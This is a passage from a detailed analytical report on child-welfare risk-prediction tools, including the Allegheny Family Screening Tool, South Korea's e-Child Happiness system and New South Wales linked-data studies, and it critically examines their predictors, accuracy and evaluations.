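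| Model, shorter list | 12,000 | 1,630 | 14% |

So when the two lists are the same length, the model's is better by about half, and most of the jump to 30% comes from flagging far fewer pupils. The shorter list still helps a district with limited places, because the old rule gave it no way to choose among the 22,000. But flagging fewer pupils also lowers sensitivity, and the top 1% contained only about a tenth of the pupils who later had a case.

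The size of the model's advantage over chance is also unclear, because Borhani and colleagues give the precision of a random list as 6% in their summary and 2.8% in their results. They got the lower figure by dividing 8,500 young offenders by 300,000 student ID numbers. Some students had more than one number, so the true base rate must be higher than 2.8%.

In the Milwaukee results, the strongest predictor of later offending was the number of times the district attorney's office had logged the child as abused or neglected and in need of protection. Age came second, followed by discipline incidents in the past two years and average days absent. The results therefore show that child protection records help predict later offending, but not that school records help predict abuse.

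The target outcome was also narrow. Police made about 16,000 juvenile arrests in 2012, but the district attorney's data included 1,923 incidents for that year, so the model was trained on the more serious cases.

Borhani and colleagues had not yet shown that being on the list helped pupils. They were still planning trials with the city, and they said that the effectiveness of the support programs was an assumption that needed checking. Such evidence is often missing in school risk scoring. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023), which examines dropout scores used across the same state, notes that schools had invested heavily in such systems despite large gaps in the evidence on whether they work.

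### South Korea's quarterly search

South Korea uses linked records to look for children whom nobody has reported. Its national system, e-Child Happiness, began in March 2018. The Korea Times (2018) reported that the health and education ministries, the national health insurer and the disease control agency were pooling data that included days absent from school. The system has also used records of missed vaccinations and health checks. *Reducing At-Risk Children and Adolescents in the Welfare Blind Spot*, in The Asia Business Daily, adds a parent's history of child abuse and a household's loss of electricity or water.

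Jo reported in *Ministry of Health and Welfare to Conduct Emergency Inspection of 5,000 Children* that by 2022 the government was analyzing 44 types of data and picking out 25,000 to 30,000 children every quarter. Local officials then visit the children at home.

Long absence seems to carry limited weight. Jo reported that the system included it but might still miss a child with long absences. The ministry ordered extra visits to about 5,000 children with signs such as long absence or severe poverty. Officials later checked directly on pupils with more than seven days of unexcused absence, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Comprehensive Survey of Students with Unexcused Absences Over 7 Days*. They also planned to match long absences against closed abuse cases and jointly inspect any child who appeared on both lists. This rule needs no risk score, and it uses absence where it is probably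 most informative, in families with a known history.

In 2026 the emphasis moved to medical records and younger children. The ministry announced a survey of about 58,000 children under six who had never had a health check or vaccination, Financial News (2026) reported. By September officials had covered more than 30,000 of them. According to The Korea Times, they had connected 8,800 children to services and referred 199 cases to the police. Edaily's *병원 기록 없는 아이 6만명…집에 찾아가 보니* (2026), a Korean news report from December, describes a visit to a poorly nourished one-year-old, too young to have a school record, whose guardian had mental health problems. The local authority arranged developmental support for the child and parenting classes and counseling for the guardian.

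The 199 police referrals equal about 0.7% of the children covered. The Korea Times did not report how many the police confirmed as abuse. Even if they confirmed all 199, that would be less than 1% of the 23,648 abuse cases South Korea confirmed in 2025, according to SETN.

An earlier survey allows a rough comparison because officials chose the children by age, not by risk. They set out to visit 29,084 three-year-olds. Lee's *Police and Ministry of Welfare Conduct Full Survey of 29,000 Three-Year-Old Children* reported five suspected cases of abuse, three of which investigators confirmed as neglect. The rate of police referrals in the 2026 sweep was about 40 times the survey's rate of suspected cases, so missed medical care probably helps to find children in trouble.

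The size of that gap is unreliable, though, because officials' habits change. In the earlier survey, they connected 0.6% of the three-year-olds to services. The Asia Business Daily's *Completed Full Survey on Location and Safety of 24,000 Children Aged 3* reports a share of 8.4% in another survey of about 24,000 children of the same age. The children's needs are unlikely to have differed that much.

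Officials know that most visits find nothing wrong. In *22년생 우리 아이, 잘 지내나요?* (조, 2026), an official who runs the program in a Seoul district says that finding one child in crisis among 100 homes would make the visits worthwhile. The other 99 families are also visited because of what their records contained or lacked, and under the 2026 rules a household that refuses a follow-up visit can expect police involvement.

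## Court, jail and police records, and Allegheny County's use of them

Justice records appeal to developers mainly because they add information about children too young to have school attendance records. The adults in a baby's home may have years of police, court and jail records. Most of these records describe what an adult did to someone other than the child, sometimes before the child was born, so the developer has to decide what an entry shows about the child's home now.

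### What each record shows

A domestic violence call is first recorded in an emergency dispatcher's log, which holds the address, the time and the caller's account, but often no child's name. If officers attend, their report can add who was hurt, who did it and whether children were in the room. A recent police report of violence by an adult who still lives with the child is about as close as justice data comes to evidence of present danger. The number of calls about an address is a much poorer guide, because a neighbor may report every argument and a frightened victim may stop calling. If each call raises the child's risk score, a mother who calls the police for help makes her family look more dangerous.

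An arrest shows that an officer thought there were grounds to detain someone. When no conviction follows, the person may be innocent, or the case may have collapsed because the main witness, often the person's partner, would not testify, and the record seldom shows which. Leaving these arrests out of a model therefore misses some real violence, but including them treats some false accusations as fact. The charge and date help developers judge relevance, since an arrest last month for assaulting a partner has a bearing on a child's safety that a shoplifting arrest from ten years ago lacks.

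A jail booking record shows that someone was in custody between two dates. The reason could be a new charge, a sentence, a missed court hearing or bail the person could not pay. The effect on a child depends on who is in jail. If a mother who lives alone with her son is in jail tonight, the hotline worker needs to know who is looking after him. If a violent stepfather is in jail, the boy may be safer for now, and the release date matters more than the booking date.

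Juvenile probation is court-ordered supervision of a young person, usually after an offense. A child's probation record describes the child's conduct, which could be a reaction to abuse, a danger to a younger sibling, or neither, while a parent's record describes how the parent behaved as a teenager. Juvenile cases can also distort the outcome a model is trained to predict, because a judge can send a young offender to a residential facility. If the data count this as a placement, the model will partly predict the consequences of an offense instead of danger at home.

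A custody order sets out which parent a child lives with and when the other may visit. It does not establish that either parent has done harm, but the dispute behind it can add many reports to a child protection file. The first version of Allegheny County's tool included a model that predicted repeat referrals. Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019) acknowledge in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, the methodology report for version 2, that high scores from this model could reflect custody disputes that led to frequent calls about the same issue.

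A protection order forbids one person from contacting or approaching another. US judges can usually issue a temporary order based on the applicant's account alone, and a longer one after a hearing or with the other side's agreement. A temporary order therefore shows that someone recently alleged violence or threats. Either kind may mean that the dangerous adult has left the home. If that adult returns in violation of the order, the violation is much stronger evidence of current danger than the order was.

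Whether a record is evidence of present danger depends mostly on how recent it is, whether the adult still has contact with the child, and whether the conduct harmed someone in the household. Knowing only that a parent was once in jail doesn't answer any of these questions. It may still improve a prediction, because people with a jail history differ on average from other people in their rates of poverty and addiction and in how closely officials watch them. A screener deciding whether a child is safe tonight has reason to prefer records that show present danger over records that only improve prediction, while a developer who cares only about accuracy does not.

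### Whom the Allegheny tool scores

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has 1.2 million people. It has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since August 2016. *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2024) describes the tool as the first automated predictive risk model to help child protection staff make decisions. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan helped build it.

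Pennsylvania law divides referrals into two classes. The county must investigate any referral that alleges abuse or severe neglect. The other class, "general protective services", covers matters such as less severe neglect, truancy and parents' drug use, and county staff may investigate these referrals or dismiss them. About four in five referrals are in this general class. The software scores both classes, but the score influences only decisions about general referrals.

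The tool scores every child on the referral, including those the caller did not name as victims. County staff had told the developers that the "victim" label was somewhat arbitrary. The tool does not score children nobody has reported, although the county has a separate program for newborns, described in *Using a Predictive Risk Model to Prioritize Families for Prevention Services* (Vaithianathan, Benavides-Prado and colleagues, 2025).

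### Removal as the target outcome

The developers wanted to predict long-term risk, to complement screeners' focus on the current allegation. They could not train a model on deaths and near-deaths because there were too few cases. *Developing Predictive Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (Vaithianathan, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues, 2017), the report on version 1, reports that between April 2010 and February 2015 only 21 children had a referral more than 50 days before such an event. The developers also could not use substantiated maltreatment, because it lacks a very meaningful definition for general referrals.

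Version 1 therefore used two models. One predicted whether a child would enter foster care within two years if the county investigated, and the other predicted whether someone would report the child again within two years if it didn't. In November 2018, version 2 dropped the second model, partly because of the problem with custody disputes. Screeners had also found that its high scores often didn't match the cases they thought worth investigating, and a comparison with hospital records suggested that it added nothing to the first model.

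Since then the target outcome has been a court-ordered removal within two years. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' current web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, instead describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years". That is a looser claim, since removal is only a proxy for harm.

The developers checked the scores against hospital records. In version 1, 3.14% of children with the top score had a hospital visit for physical assault, compared with 0.18% of those with the lowest. In version 2, children flagged as high risk had 1.46 times the odds of a later visit for an abusive injury, and 1.73 times the odds for injuries in general. As a placebo test, the developers also checked cancer, which abuse does not cause. The odds ratio was 1.23, too close to 1 to rule out chance. These figures do not support Vaithianathan and colleagues'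 conclusion that the tool identifies children at risk of abuse-related injuries only. The link with abusive injuries was weaker than the link with all injuries, and the margin of error for cancer (0.95 to 1.61) covers the whole range for abusive injury (1.34 to 1.59). The scores track some harm, but they may also track poor health or frequent use of the hospital.

### From a name to a set of predictors

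The screener first collects the names of everyone involved, including other adults at the address, and searches for them in the child welfare system. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Ethical Analysis* (2017), anyone already known to the county has an ID number that immediately links to their health, court and welfare records. Anyone who has no number, or whom the screener can't confidently identify, gets a temporary one with no history attached.

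In its first four months, the tool gave no score unless a child on the referral already had an ID number. This excluded many newborns whose parents had long records. From the end of November 2016, an existing ID number for any child or adult on the referral was enough, so a baby could receive a score based largely on the parents' records.

The software then builds a history for each person according to their role in the referral, such as parent, alleged perpetrator or other child. It calculates whether the person was ever in a given system, whether they are in it now, and how long they spent in it over various periods. Version 2 kept 126 of 451 candidate predictors. Of those 126, 25 come from jail or juvenile probation records.

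| Person on the referral | Jail predictors | Juvenile probation predictors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Child being scored | In jail now; ever in jail | On probation now; ever on probation; months and share of months in past year |
| Other alleged victims | Months in past year; months in past two years; share of months in past year | Months and share of months in past three years |
| Other children | None | Months and share of months in past year |
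| Parents | Months and share of months in past year; the same for past three years | Ever on probation |
| Alleged perpetrators | Ever in jail; months and share of months in past year | On probation now; ever on probation |
| Other people | In jail now | Ever on probation |

The 25 predictors contain fewer than 25 separate facts, because one jail stay can change several of them. If someone calls on July 1 about a two-year-old whose father spent March and April in the county jail, his stay changes all four jail predictors for parents. One person can have several roles, so if the caller also names the father as the alleged perpetrator, the same stay changes the three predictors for that role. For any one person, two months in the past year and 17% of the past year are also the same fact in different units.

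None of the 25 predictors records a charge, a conviction or a victim, so two months in jail for an unpaid bail bond count the same as two months for beating a partner. Some predictors describe the present, such as whether a person is in jail now, but others could reach back decades, such as whether a parent was ever on juvenile probation. Missing data count as zero, so a parent whose only jail time was in another county will look the same as one who has never been in jail.

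Version 1 also drew on jail bookings, but its published list of weighted predictors includes none based on them. Its placement model used five juvenile probation predictors, such as whether the child being scored was on probation at the time of the call. The change does not prove that jail records had become more informative, because version 2 used a different selection method and no longer had public benefit records, which may have carried some of the same information about poor families. For version 1, Vaithianathan and colleagues warned that a strong predictor might drop out because it overlapped with others.

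The county gives out the weights on request but did not print them in either report, so the list doesn't show whether a month in jail raises or lowers a score, or by how much. The direction matters to disputes over the tool's treatment of Black and disabled families, since criminal justice history correlates with race.

### How the model chooses its predictors

For version 1, the developers used probit regression, which adds up weighted predictors and converts the total into a probability. They first discarded the predictors with the weakest statistical relationship to the outcome. They then refitted the model on 50 random samples, each 30% of the data, and kept the predictors that remained clearly related to the outcome. They kept 112 of more than 800 candidates in one model or the other. The developers admit that their cut-offs were rather arbitrary.

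Version 2 uses a method called LASSO, which selects predictors and sets their weights in one step. It looks for the weights *w* that minimize

prediction error + λ(|*w*₁| + |*w*₂| + … + |*w*ₙ|)

The second term penalizes large weights. A predictor gets a nonzero weight only if that weight reduces the error by more than it adds to the penalty. All other weights are set to exactly zero. A larger λ leaves fewer predictors. To tune the model, the developers divided the training data into ten parts, trained on nine and tested on the tenth, and repeated this until every part had been used for testing.

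Researchers fitted and tested the model on 45,801 of 82,211 records, each covering one child on one referral. They used only referrals that staff had chosen to investigate, which makes sense because a child whose referral was dismissed was less likely to be removed, whatever the danger at home. But the tool scores every new call, including kinds that screeners usually dismissed, and the data used to fit it contain fewer relevant examples of those.

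The developers also corrected an error in how they had tested version 1. When they split the data into training and test sets, they kept each child's records together, but siblings could end up in different sets. A model could then look accurate partly because it had been trained on the same family's history and outcome. Version 1's reported AUC of about 0.77 was therefore too high. The 2017 report also gave an AUC of 0.88 for a random forest, a more complex method. In the version 2 tests, which kept the children on each referral together, the random forest and LASSO both scored about 0.76, so most of the random forest's earlier lead probably came from the testing error. The developers chose LASSO because a simple set of weights is easier to check and repair.

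### What the call screener sees

The software converts each child's predicted risk into a score from 1 to 20, with 5% of past records in each band. A score of 20 means that the child's predicted risk ranks in the top 5%, but it is not a probability. About 55% of the test cases with that score ended in a placement within two years.

The screener sees only the highest score among the children on a referral, so large families are more likely to reach the top bands. Scores of 18 to 20 cover 15% of child records, but version 2 classed 24% of referrals as high risk. In the test data, it flagged 54% of the referrals that led to a placement, and a child later entered care in 48% of the referrals it flagged.

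For most referrals, the screener sees the numeric score on a bar that runs from green to red. In version 2, the software displays "High-Risk Protocol" instead when a referral scores above 17 and involves a child of 16 or under. It then sets the decision to "investigate", and a supervisor who disagrees must give written reasons. A low-risk protocol recommends dismissing the referral. It initially applied to scores of 10 or below when every child was at least 12, and covered only 4% of referrals. In October 2019 the county extended it to scores of 12 or below when every child was at least 7.

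Investigators and caseworkers never see the score. In a review of research on the tool, Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) presents this as a safeguard that keeps the score out of decisions to open a case or remove a child. Hiding the score also limits a feedback problem, since a high score cannot directly lead an investigator to seek the removal it predicted. The score can still affect removals indirectly, because an investigator may find reasons to act that nobody would have found if the county had dismissed the call.

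Screeners don't follow the score automatically. In the tool's first year, a fault caused it to display some wrong scores, and the county's review cites a study by De-Arteaga and colleagues in which decisions followed the correct scores more closely than the displayed ones. The same review summarizes interviews by Kawakami and colleagues, who found that screeners did not know which data the tool used or how it weighted them. Some reran it with slightly different details to try to work this out. A screener who sees a score of 18 therefore can't tell whether it reflects a father who is in jail now or a mother who was on probation at 15.

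### Version 3 and the records left out

The county has changed the data the tool uses mainly for technical reasons. Version 2 added birth records, which had not regularly reached the county's data warehouse when the developers built version 1. It dropped public benefit records because they had changed since the period the training data covered, and most mental health and addiction predictors because the diagnostic categories had changed. The developers planned to restore some of these in a new form, so the removal was not meant to protect privacy.

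In April 2024, Rittenhouse and colleagues described version 3 as the most recent version, with scores in use from July 2019. They say it uses child protection history, the child's birth record, and past and present involvement with the courts, the jail and other county systems. They refer readers to an earlier methodology report for the full list of predictors. That report appears to be the one for version 2, so the list may have changed little. The county's current web page shows that the tool is still in use, but it gives no version number and lists no data sources beyond the warehouse.

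That warehouse holds much more than the sources listed in version 2's methodology report. *Using Integrated Data to Support Practice*, an undated set of slides from the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, lists family court, criminal court, the Pittsburgh police, 911 dispatches, Pittsburgh's public schools and ten other school districts.

The county's developers gave reasons for leaving out only the school data. In 2017 they wrote that only some of the county's school districts shared records, and that they did not expect additional sources to make the model much more accurate. The first reason is sound, because a child in a district that doesn't share records would look like a child with no problems at school. They had not tested the school data, so the second reason was an expectation.

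Neither the methodology reports nor the slides explain why police, family court and 911 records were left out. Police records may have had the same problem as school records, since Pittsburgh's officers do not cover the suburbs. Dispatch logs are also hard to link to people because they start from an address.

Some school and police information still enters the model through the referral. Version 2 has a predictor for whether the current referral alleges truancy, and version 1 had one for whether the police made the referral. Screeners can also look up information themselves, so leaving a source out of the model doesn't keep it out of the decision. Before the tool existed, they consulted court and criminal justice databases, phoned schools, and saw adults' arrest records in the warehouse.

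In arguing for the tool in 2017, its developers said that a father's recent contact with the criminal justice system might influence the decision about one child and be ignored for another, because screeners had no time to read everything and no agreed way to weigh it. The tool applies the same weights to every family, but it lacks the details of the offense that a careful screener might have read.

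### Did the tool change who was investigated?

The county hired two Stanford University researchers to evaluate the tool's effects. The first study, *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2019), compared about 31,000 children referred before the launch with about 34,000 referred between December 2016 and May 2018. The researchers looked for a break in monthly trends and adjusted for differences between the two groups. The county had decided against a randomized trial, mainly for practical reasons.

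Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) reported mixed results. The share of investigated children who seemed to need help rose, as measured by whether an investigator opened a case or someone reported the child again within two months. This is reasonably good evidence that screeners were choosing better, since the investigators had not seen the scores. But the improvement faded somewhat over time. Decisions to dismiss a referral did not improve, and dismissed children aged 4 to 6 became slightly more likely to be reported again. The county blamed its decision, made at the tool's launch, to stop requiring a home visit before dismissing referrals about children of that age.

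The evaluation also found no gain in consistency between screeners, but with only 11 screeners to compare, it could have detected only a large gain. Staff investigated 61% of the referrals that version 1 labeled "mandatory".

The second study, *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2023), covers the LASSO tool from late October 2019, which was version 3 according to Rittenhouse and colleagues' dates. The researchers again compared this period with the one before the launch, and used the tool to calculate the scores that earlier children would have received. The figures below cover general referrals and are not adjusted for other differences.

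| Risk group | Investigated before the tool | Investigated with the tool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low-risk protocol | 31.3% | 19.5% |
| Low | 36.3% | 26.9% |
| Medium | 46.5% | 40.0% |
| High | 51.9% | 52.9% |
| High-risk protocol | 50.8% | 81.9% |
| All | 45.4% | 49.7% |

The rate changed most by far in the group where the software sets the decision to "investigate" by default. It hardly moved in the next group down, where screeners saw a high score but no default. This suggests the default had more effect than the score alone, though the tool probably also helped screeners dismiss low-risk calls.

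The evidence on what happened to the children afterward is weaker. The share of investigated children with another referral within 180 days rose from 23.4% before the tool to 30.0% with it. Adjusting for risk, age, the pandemic and other factors turned this increase into a decrease of 1.2 percentage points, so the result depends heavily on the statistical model.

Removals within 180 days of an investigation fell by 2.7 points after adjustment. They also fell by 1.5 points among abuse referrals, which the county must always investigate and where the tool played no part. Investigators also became less likely to open a case, by 20% for general referrals and 18.4% for abuse referrals, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]* (2023). Because the declines were similar for both types of referral, other changes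 in county policy are a more likely cause than the tool.

Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince say that they could not fully separate the tool's effects from those of the policies or of COVID-19, which closed schools partway through the study. They conclude that the whole package "modestly improved a range of outcomes". The second study can't show whether the early gains lasted, because it compares two periods more than three years apart and tests a different version of the tool. It shows that screeners were still making different choices three years after the launch. Neither study compared the tool with a version that had no jail or probation records, so the results don't show how much those records contributed.

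## How much accuracy the added records bring

A developer could settle what Allegheny's evaluations left open with an ablation test, which means retraining the tool without its jail and probation records and scoring the same past referrals with both versions. If the AUC falls from 0.76 to 0.75, the records add 0.01 to that model's AUC. If it doesn't fall, the county is searching people's jail histories without ranking children any more accurately.

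Few studies have tested how much accuracy school and justice records add to child welfare risk models, and the most thorough test concerns youth offending. Some of the evidence therefore comes from studies of related questions.

### Why a strong predictor can add nothing

A record that is correlated with removal may not improve a model, because the model may already have the same information from another source. In a made-up example, an agency receives reports about 1,000 children, 100 of whom later enter care. The agency knows which families have a long child protection history and is considering adding parents' jail records.

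| Child protection history | Entered care, parent has a jail record | Entered care, no jail record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Long | 42 of 150 (28%) | 28 of 100 (28%) |
| Short or none | 2 of 50 (4%) | 28 of 700 (4%) |
| All children | 44 of 200 (22%) | 56 of 800 (7%) |

In the bottom row, children whose parent has a jail record are three times as likely to enter care as other children, but within each row above, the two groups are equally likely to. Parents with long child protection histories are more likely to have been in jail, and in this example the history accounts for all of the extra risk. Adding jail records to a model that already has the history would make it no more accurate.

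Real records never overlap this neatly, but a lot of overlap is likely because so many child protection files begin with a call from a teacher or police officer.

Overlap also makes ablation tests easy to misread. If two sources carry the same information, removing either one barely reduces accuracy, because the other still supplies that information. Removing both might reduce accuracy a great deal, so a developer who finds that no single source matters has not shown that the sources are useless together.

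An agency deciding whether to sign an agreement with a school district needs to know how much the AUC rises when school records are added to the files it already uses. Researchers seldom report this increase.

### Six indicators from New South Wales

The study closest to the question, *Inter-agency indicators of out-of-home-care placement by age 13–14 years* (Green, 2019), looked for the smallest set of health, justice and education indicators that could identify children who enter care by that age. It linked records on 72,079 children in New South Wales, Australia, and their parents. Child protection services knew of 16,606 of the children, and 1,239 had been placed in care at least once.

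The team started with 17 indicators and kept six.

| Indicator | Type of record |
| --- | --- |
| A teacher reported problems at home | Education |
| The mother had faced a criminal charge | Justice |
| The father had been in custody | Justice |
| The mother had a mental disorder | Health |
| The mother smoked during pregnancy | Health |
| The mother was under 25 at the birth | Birth |

According to the NSW Department of Communities and Justice's *What risk factors are associated with being placed in out-of-home care?* (2020), all 17 indicators together classified children with 96% accuracy, and the six alone with 95%. The other eleven, which included the father's criminal charges and the mother's time in custody, added only about one percentage point because, as in the made-up example, they were largely redundant.

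The 95% figure is harder to interpret. It comes from comparing the 1,239 children who entered care with 55,473 children nobody had ever reported. Children in care made up only 2.2% of the two groups, so a rule that predicted no placements would be right about 97.8% of the time. If the 95% is the share of children classified correctly, it is worse than the result of that rule. If it is closer to an AUC, it is very high, but children in care are much easier to tell apart from children nobody has reported than from other children reported to a hotline.

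Green also reports that flagging children with at least four of the six indicators gave a specificity of 99.6%, meaning that 99.6% of children without the outcome were not flagged. Among 55,473 never-reported children, the remaining 0.4% would be about 220 wrong flags. Whether that is tolerable depends on how many children in care had four or more indicators. If a fifth of them did, slightly over half of the flags would be right.

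For a hotline, the more useful comparison is between children who entered care and the 15,367 who were reported but stayed at home. Children who entered care were more than six times as likely as unreported children to have a mother with a mental disorder, and more than four times as likely to have had a parent in custody. Compared with the reported children who stayed at home, they were more than four times as likely to have a mother with a mental disorder and more than three times as likely to have had a parent in custody. A justice record therefore still helps distinguish children who enter care, but less well among the children an agency would actually score.

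The 17 indicators did not include the family's own child protection history. The study can therefore show that justice and health records help predict placement, but not that they add anything to a file that already lists earlier referrals. This evidence does not fully support the NSW Department of Communities and Justice's conclusion that government departments should routinely share this information.

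The education indicator was the strongest of all when the comparison was with never-reported children. It is one item on a national census of children starting school, in which teachers say whether problems at home affect a child's schoolwork, and it doesn't measure attendance or discipline. Teachers can draw on what they know about the family, which attendance records don't include. The result therefore supports using teachers' judgments but only weakly supports linking attendance registers. Teachers might also answer differently if they knew the form would go to child protection.

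The follow-up ended too early to show much about how discipline records affect accuracy. NSW Department of Communities and Justice (2025) reports that 2.6% of the young people in the cohort had been in care by age 18, compared with 1.7% by 13 or 14. Roughly a third of those who entered care by 18 therefore first did so in their teens, when schools suspend pupils most.

### 415 predictors and a different outcome

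The largest test of linked records also comes from New South Wales. In December 2025 the state's crime statistics bureau, BOCSAR, published models built from the files of seven government agencies. The data covered 259,160 people born in the state between 1998 and 2000 and 458,963 of their parents. The researchers derived 415 predictors from records of child protection reports, hospital visits, public housing, fines, police contacts, school suspensions and much else.

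The target outcome was a young person's first proven offense before age 18, rather than maltreatment or removal. Formal cautions, referrals to a youth justice conference and offenses proven in court all counted. About 5.1% of the group had a proven offense.

The bureau trained a separate model for each age from birth to 17. Each model used only records that existed by that birthday and left out anyone who had already offended. The bureau trained the models on the oldest 80% of the group and tested them on the youngest 20%, much as an agency would train on one generation of children and score the next. It used XGBoost, which builds many small decision trees one after another, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones.

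The AUC was between 0.74 and 0.83 at every age, which is respectable, but the models never identified more than 21% of future offenders. With the records available at birth, the model flagged about 950 children a year and was right about 454 of them, who made up 11% of those who went on to offend. About 95% of the models' predictions were correct overall, but the bureau points out that a model predicting no offenses at all would be just as accurate.

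The bureau ran its ablation tests at age ten, where the full model had an AUC of about 0.81. Removing any one source lowered the AUC by less than 0.02. The AUC fell most when the bureau removed birth registrations, child protection records, fines, or the health records made around a child's birth.

The bureau also trained models on one source at a time. Police records alone gave an AUC above 0.7, as did child protection records, fines and birth registrations. Police records therefore predict well on their own, but a model can do without them. In New South Wales, children under ten cannot be charged with a crime, so police files on younger children mostly describe their parents, or the child as a victim. Other agencies evidently held much the same information about these families.

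Education records alone predicted barely better than chance at age ten. The bureau attributes this to schools having suspended few children by then. This fits the Scottish finding that younger children in care missed slightly less school than their peers.

The ablation results, however, are weaker evidence about school records than they seem. The bureau's chart appears to have no bar for the education department's attendance and suspension records. It has one for the national literacy and numeracy tests, but the models used only the Year 7 and Year 9 results. A ten-year-old does not have those results yet, so removing them could not have reduced accuracy. Homelessness records have the same problem, because they start in 2015, when everyone in the group was at least 14.

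By age 15, the most important predictors had changed completely. Six of the top eight were counts of days suspended for reasons such as disobedience or aggressive behavior. The other two were police contact as a victim and helpline reports that the young person was at risk because of their own behavior.

Suspensions were the best predictors in the mid-teens, but the model's sensitivity became very low after 14. About 40% of those who would offend before 18 had already done so, and the bureau had excluded them. It writes that it was largely unable to predict who among the rest would offend. The bureau did not repeat the ablation tests at 15, so nobody knows how much accuracy the model would have lost without suspension records. It also warns that suspensions partly reflect schools' own policies, which vary from place to place and over time.

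BOCSAR takes its single-source results as evidence for integrated data, since no source alone came near 0.81. This is a fair but limited reading. Child protection records alone scored above 0.7, so the other sources together added as much as 0.1, which is a large gain. But much of that gain may come from birth registrations and health records, with little from schools or police. The strongest predictors up to age ten were being Aboriginal and being a boy, and the models wrongly flagged Aboriginal children far more often than others. Green's team looked for a small set of indicators that did nearly as well as the full set. The bureau did not do the same with data sources, although that would have given the most useful result for an agency worried about privacy.

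### Each agency's records predict its own outcomes best

Police and fines data had an advantage in the bureau's study because police officers help create the outcome the bureau was predicting. Two other studies suggest that records commonly have this advantage when they come from an agency that helps create the outcome.

*Using Data from Schools and Child Welfare Agencies to Predict Near-Term Academic Risks* (Bruch, Cattell and colleagues, 2020) describes models built to predict absenteeism, suspensions, failed courses and low test scores in a large school district and a small charter school network in Allegheny County. School records were the strongest predictors of every outcome. The models lost little accuracy when the researchers removed records from child welfare, public benefits and other human services.

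Child welfare involvement, use of emergency homeless services and juvenile justice involvement were each associated with some school problems. Knowing that a pupil lives in a shelter might well help a teacher support that pupil, but it was less useful for the model's predictions, presumably because the pupil's grades and absences already reflected it.

The New South Wales bureau had found something similar ten years before its large study. In *Can child protection data improve the prediction of re-offending in young persons?*, Ringland, Weatherburn and Poynton (2015) followed 17,638 people aged 10 to 17 after their first, second or third formal contact with the justice system. They predicted who would reoffend within 12 months, first from demographic details and criminal history, and then with child protection reports and time in care added. Agencies need this kind of comparison, but for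 child welfare outcomes rather than reoffending. Some of the child protection predictors were statistically significant, but they did little to improve the predictions. Both versions were poor at identifying those who would reoffend.

In a sample that large, even a weak relationship can be statistically significant, meaning that it is unlikely to be due to chance. A significant predictor may therefore change few children's places in the ranking.

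By the same logic, a child protection agency's own files should be the best source for predicting removals, and some direct evidence supports this. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes a tool that predicts removal within two years in a large Colorado county. Its developers found that most of its predictive power came from the past child protection contact of the child and other household members. The tool had an AUC of 0.76 and did not use race, ethnicity, disability or the current allegation as predictors.

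Grimon and Mills compare this with 0.72 for Allegheny, a figure from an internal county report. The methodology report for version 2 of Allegheny's tool gave about 0.76. On either figure, the Colorado model did at least as well without Allegheny's range of sources. It had a large advantage in training data, with about 500,000 child records from across the state against fewer than 50,000 in Allegheny. The two places also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the extra sources. Still, a county choosing between more kinds of data and more cases of the same kind should consider the second, which requires no new access to school or jail records.

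Child protection files may predict removals well partly because they record how the same agency has treated the family before. Records from outside the agency can help check whether a model also tracks harm. In *Using Hospital Data to Predict Child Maltreatment Risk*, Putnam-Hornstein, Prindle and colleagues (2021) compared the scores of an existing California model with hospital records from San Diego County. Higher scores were associated with more maltreatment-related injuries but not with other medical visits. This is clearer evidence that a model tracks harm than Allegheny's result, where the scores tracked injuries in general at least as closely as abusive ones.

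The San Diego project also aimed to test whether hospital records would make the model more accurate, but its main findings include no figure for any gain. Checking a model against a source takes far less data than using that source to score families. Researchers can do the check once, on de-identified records, and no hotline worker needs to see anyone's hospital visits.

### Families with an empty file

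Added records can improve accuracy for one group even when average accuracy barely changes. In the Colorado county, 29% of the children in Grimon and Mills's sample came from families with no child protection history. The agency's own files contain little about these children, so outside records repeat less of what the agency already has.

In *Using family network data in child protection services*, James, McLeod and colleagues analyzed about five million relationships that New Zealand social workers recorded between 1996 and 2016. They used these family networks to predict maltreatment, then simulated giving the agency access to birth records, which would reveal some family ties sooner. Models with network data did better than models with only a child's demographic details, and models that also had birth records did best. The improvement was especially large for children reported for the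 first time.

The study probably overstates what a working agency would gain, because demographic details alone are a weak baseline. It also concerns who a child's relatives are, not their school or criminal records. Knowing that a newborn's father has two older children in care may help more than any new database, and the agency can learn this by linking files it already holds.

An agency could test this by running the ablation separately for families with and without a child protection history. If school or jail records help only with first referrals, the agency could search them only in those cases. But families referred for the first time have had the least contact with child protection and might be the most surprised to learn of a search.

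More data does not guarantee a usable model. In 2020 What Works for Children's Social Care, an English research center, reported on models it had built with four local authorities, mainly from the authorities' own social care records. None met the precision standard the researchers had set beforehand. On average, the models missed about four in five of the children at risk, and about six in ten of their flags were wrong. The researchers did not test what school or police records would have added, but a gain of 0.02 in AUC would not have made such weak models usable.

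### What 0.02 of AUC is worth

The importance of a 0.02 gain in AUC depends on how many decisions it changes. Suppose an agency receives reports about 10,000 children in a year, 1,000 of whom later enter care, and its model flags the 1,000 with the highest scores. The model has an AUC of 0.78 using only the agency's own files, and adding school and justice records raises it to 0.80.

To turn an AUC into a number of children, one has to assume something about how the scores are spread. A common assumption is that the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, with the curve for children who enter care shifted upward by *d* standard deviations. The AUC is then

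AUC = Φ(*d*/√2)

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. An AUC of 0.78 requires a shift of 1.09, and 0.80 requires 1.19. The cut-off *t* has to leave exactly 1,000 children above it:

1,000 × [1 − Φ(*t* − *d*)] + 9,000 × [1 − Φ(*t*)] = 1,000

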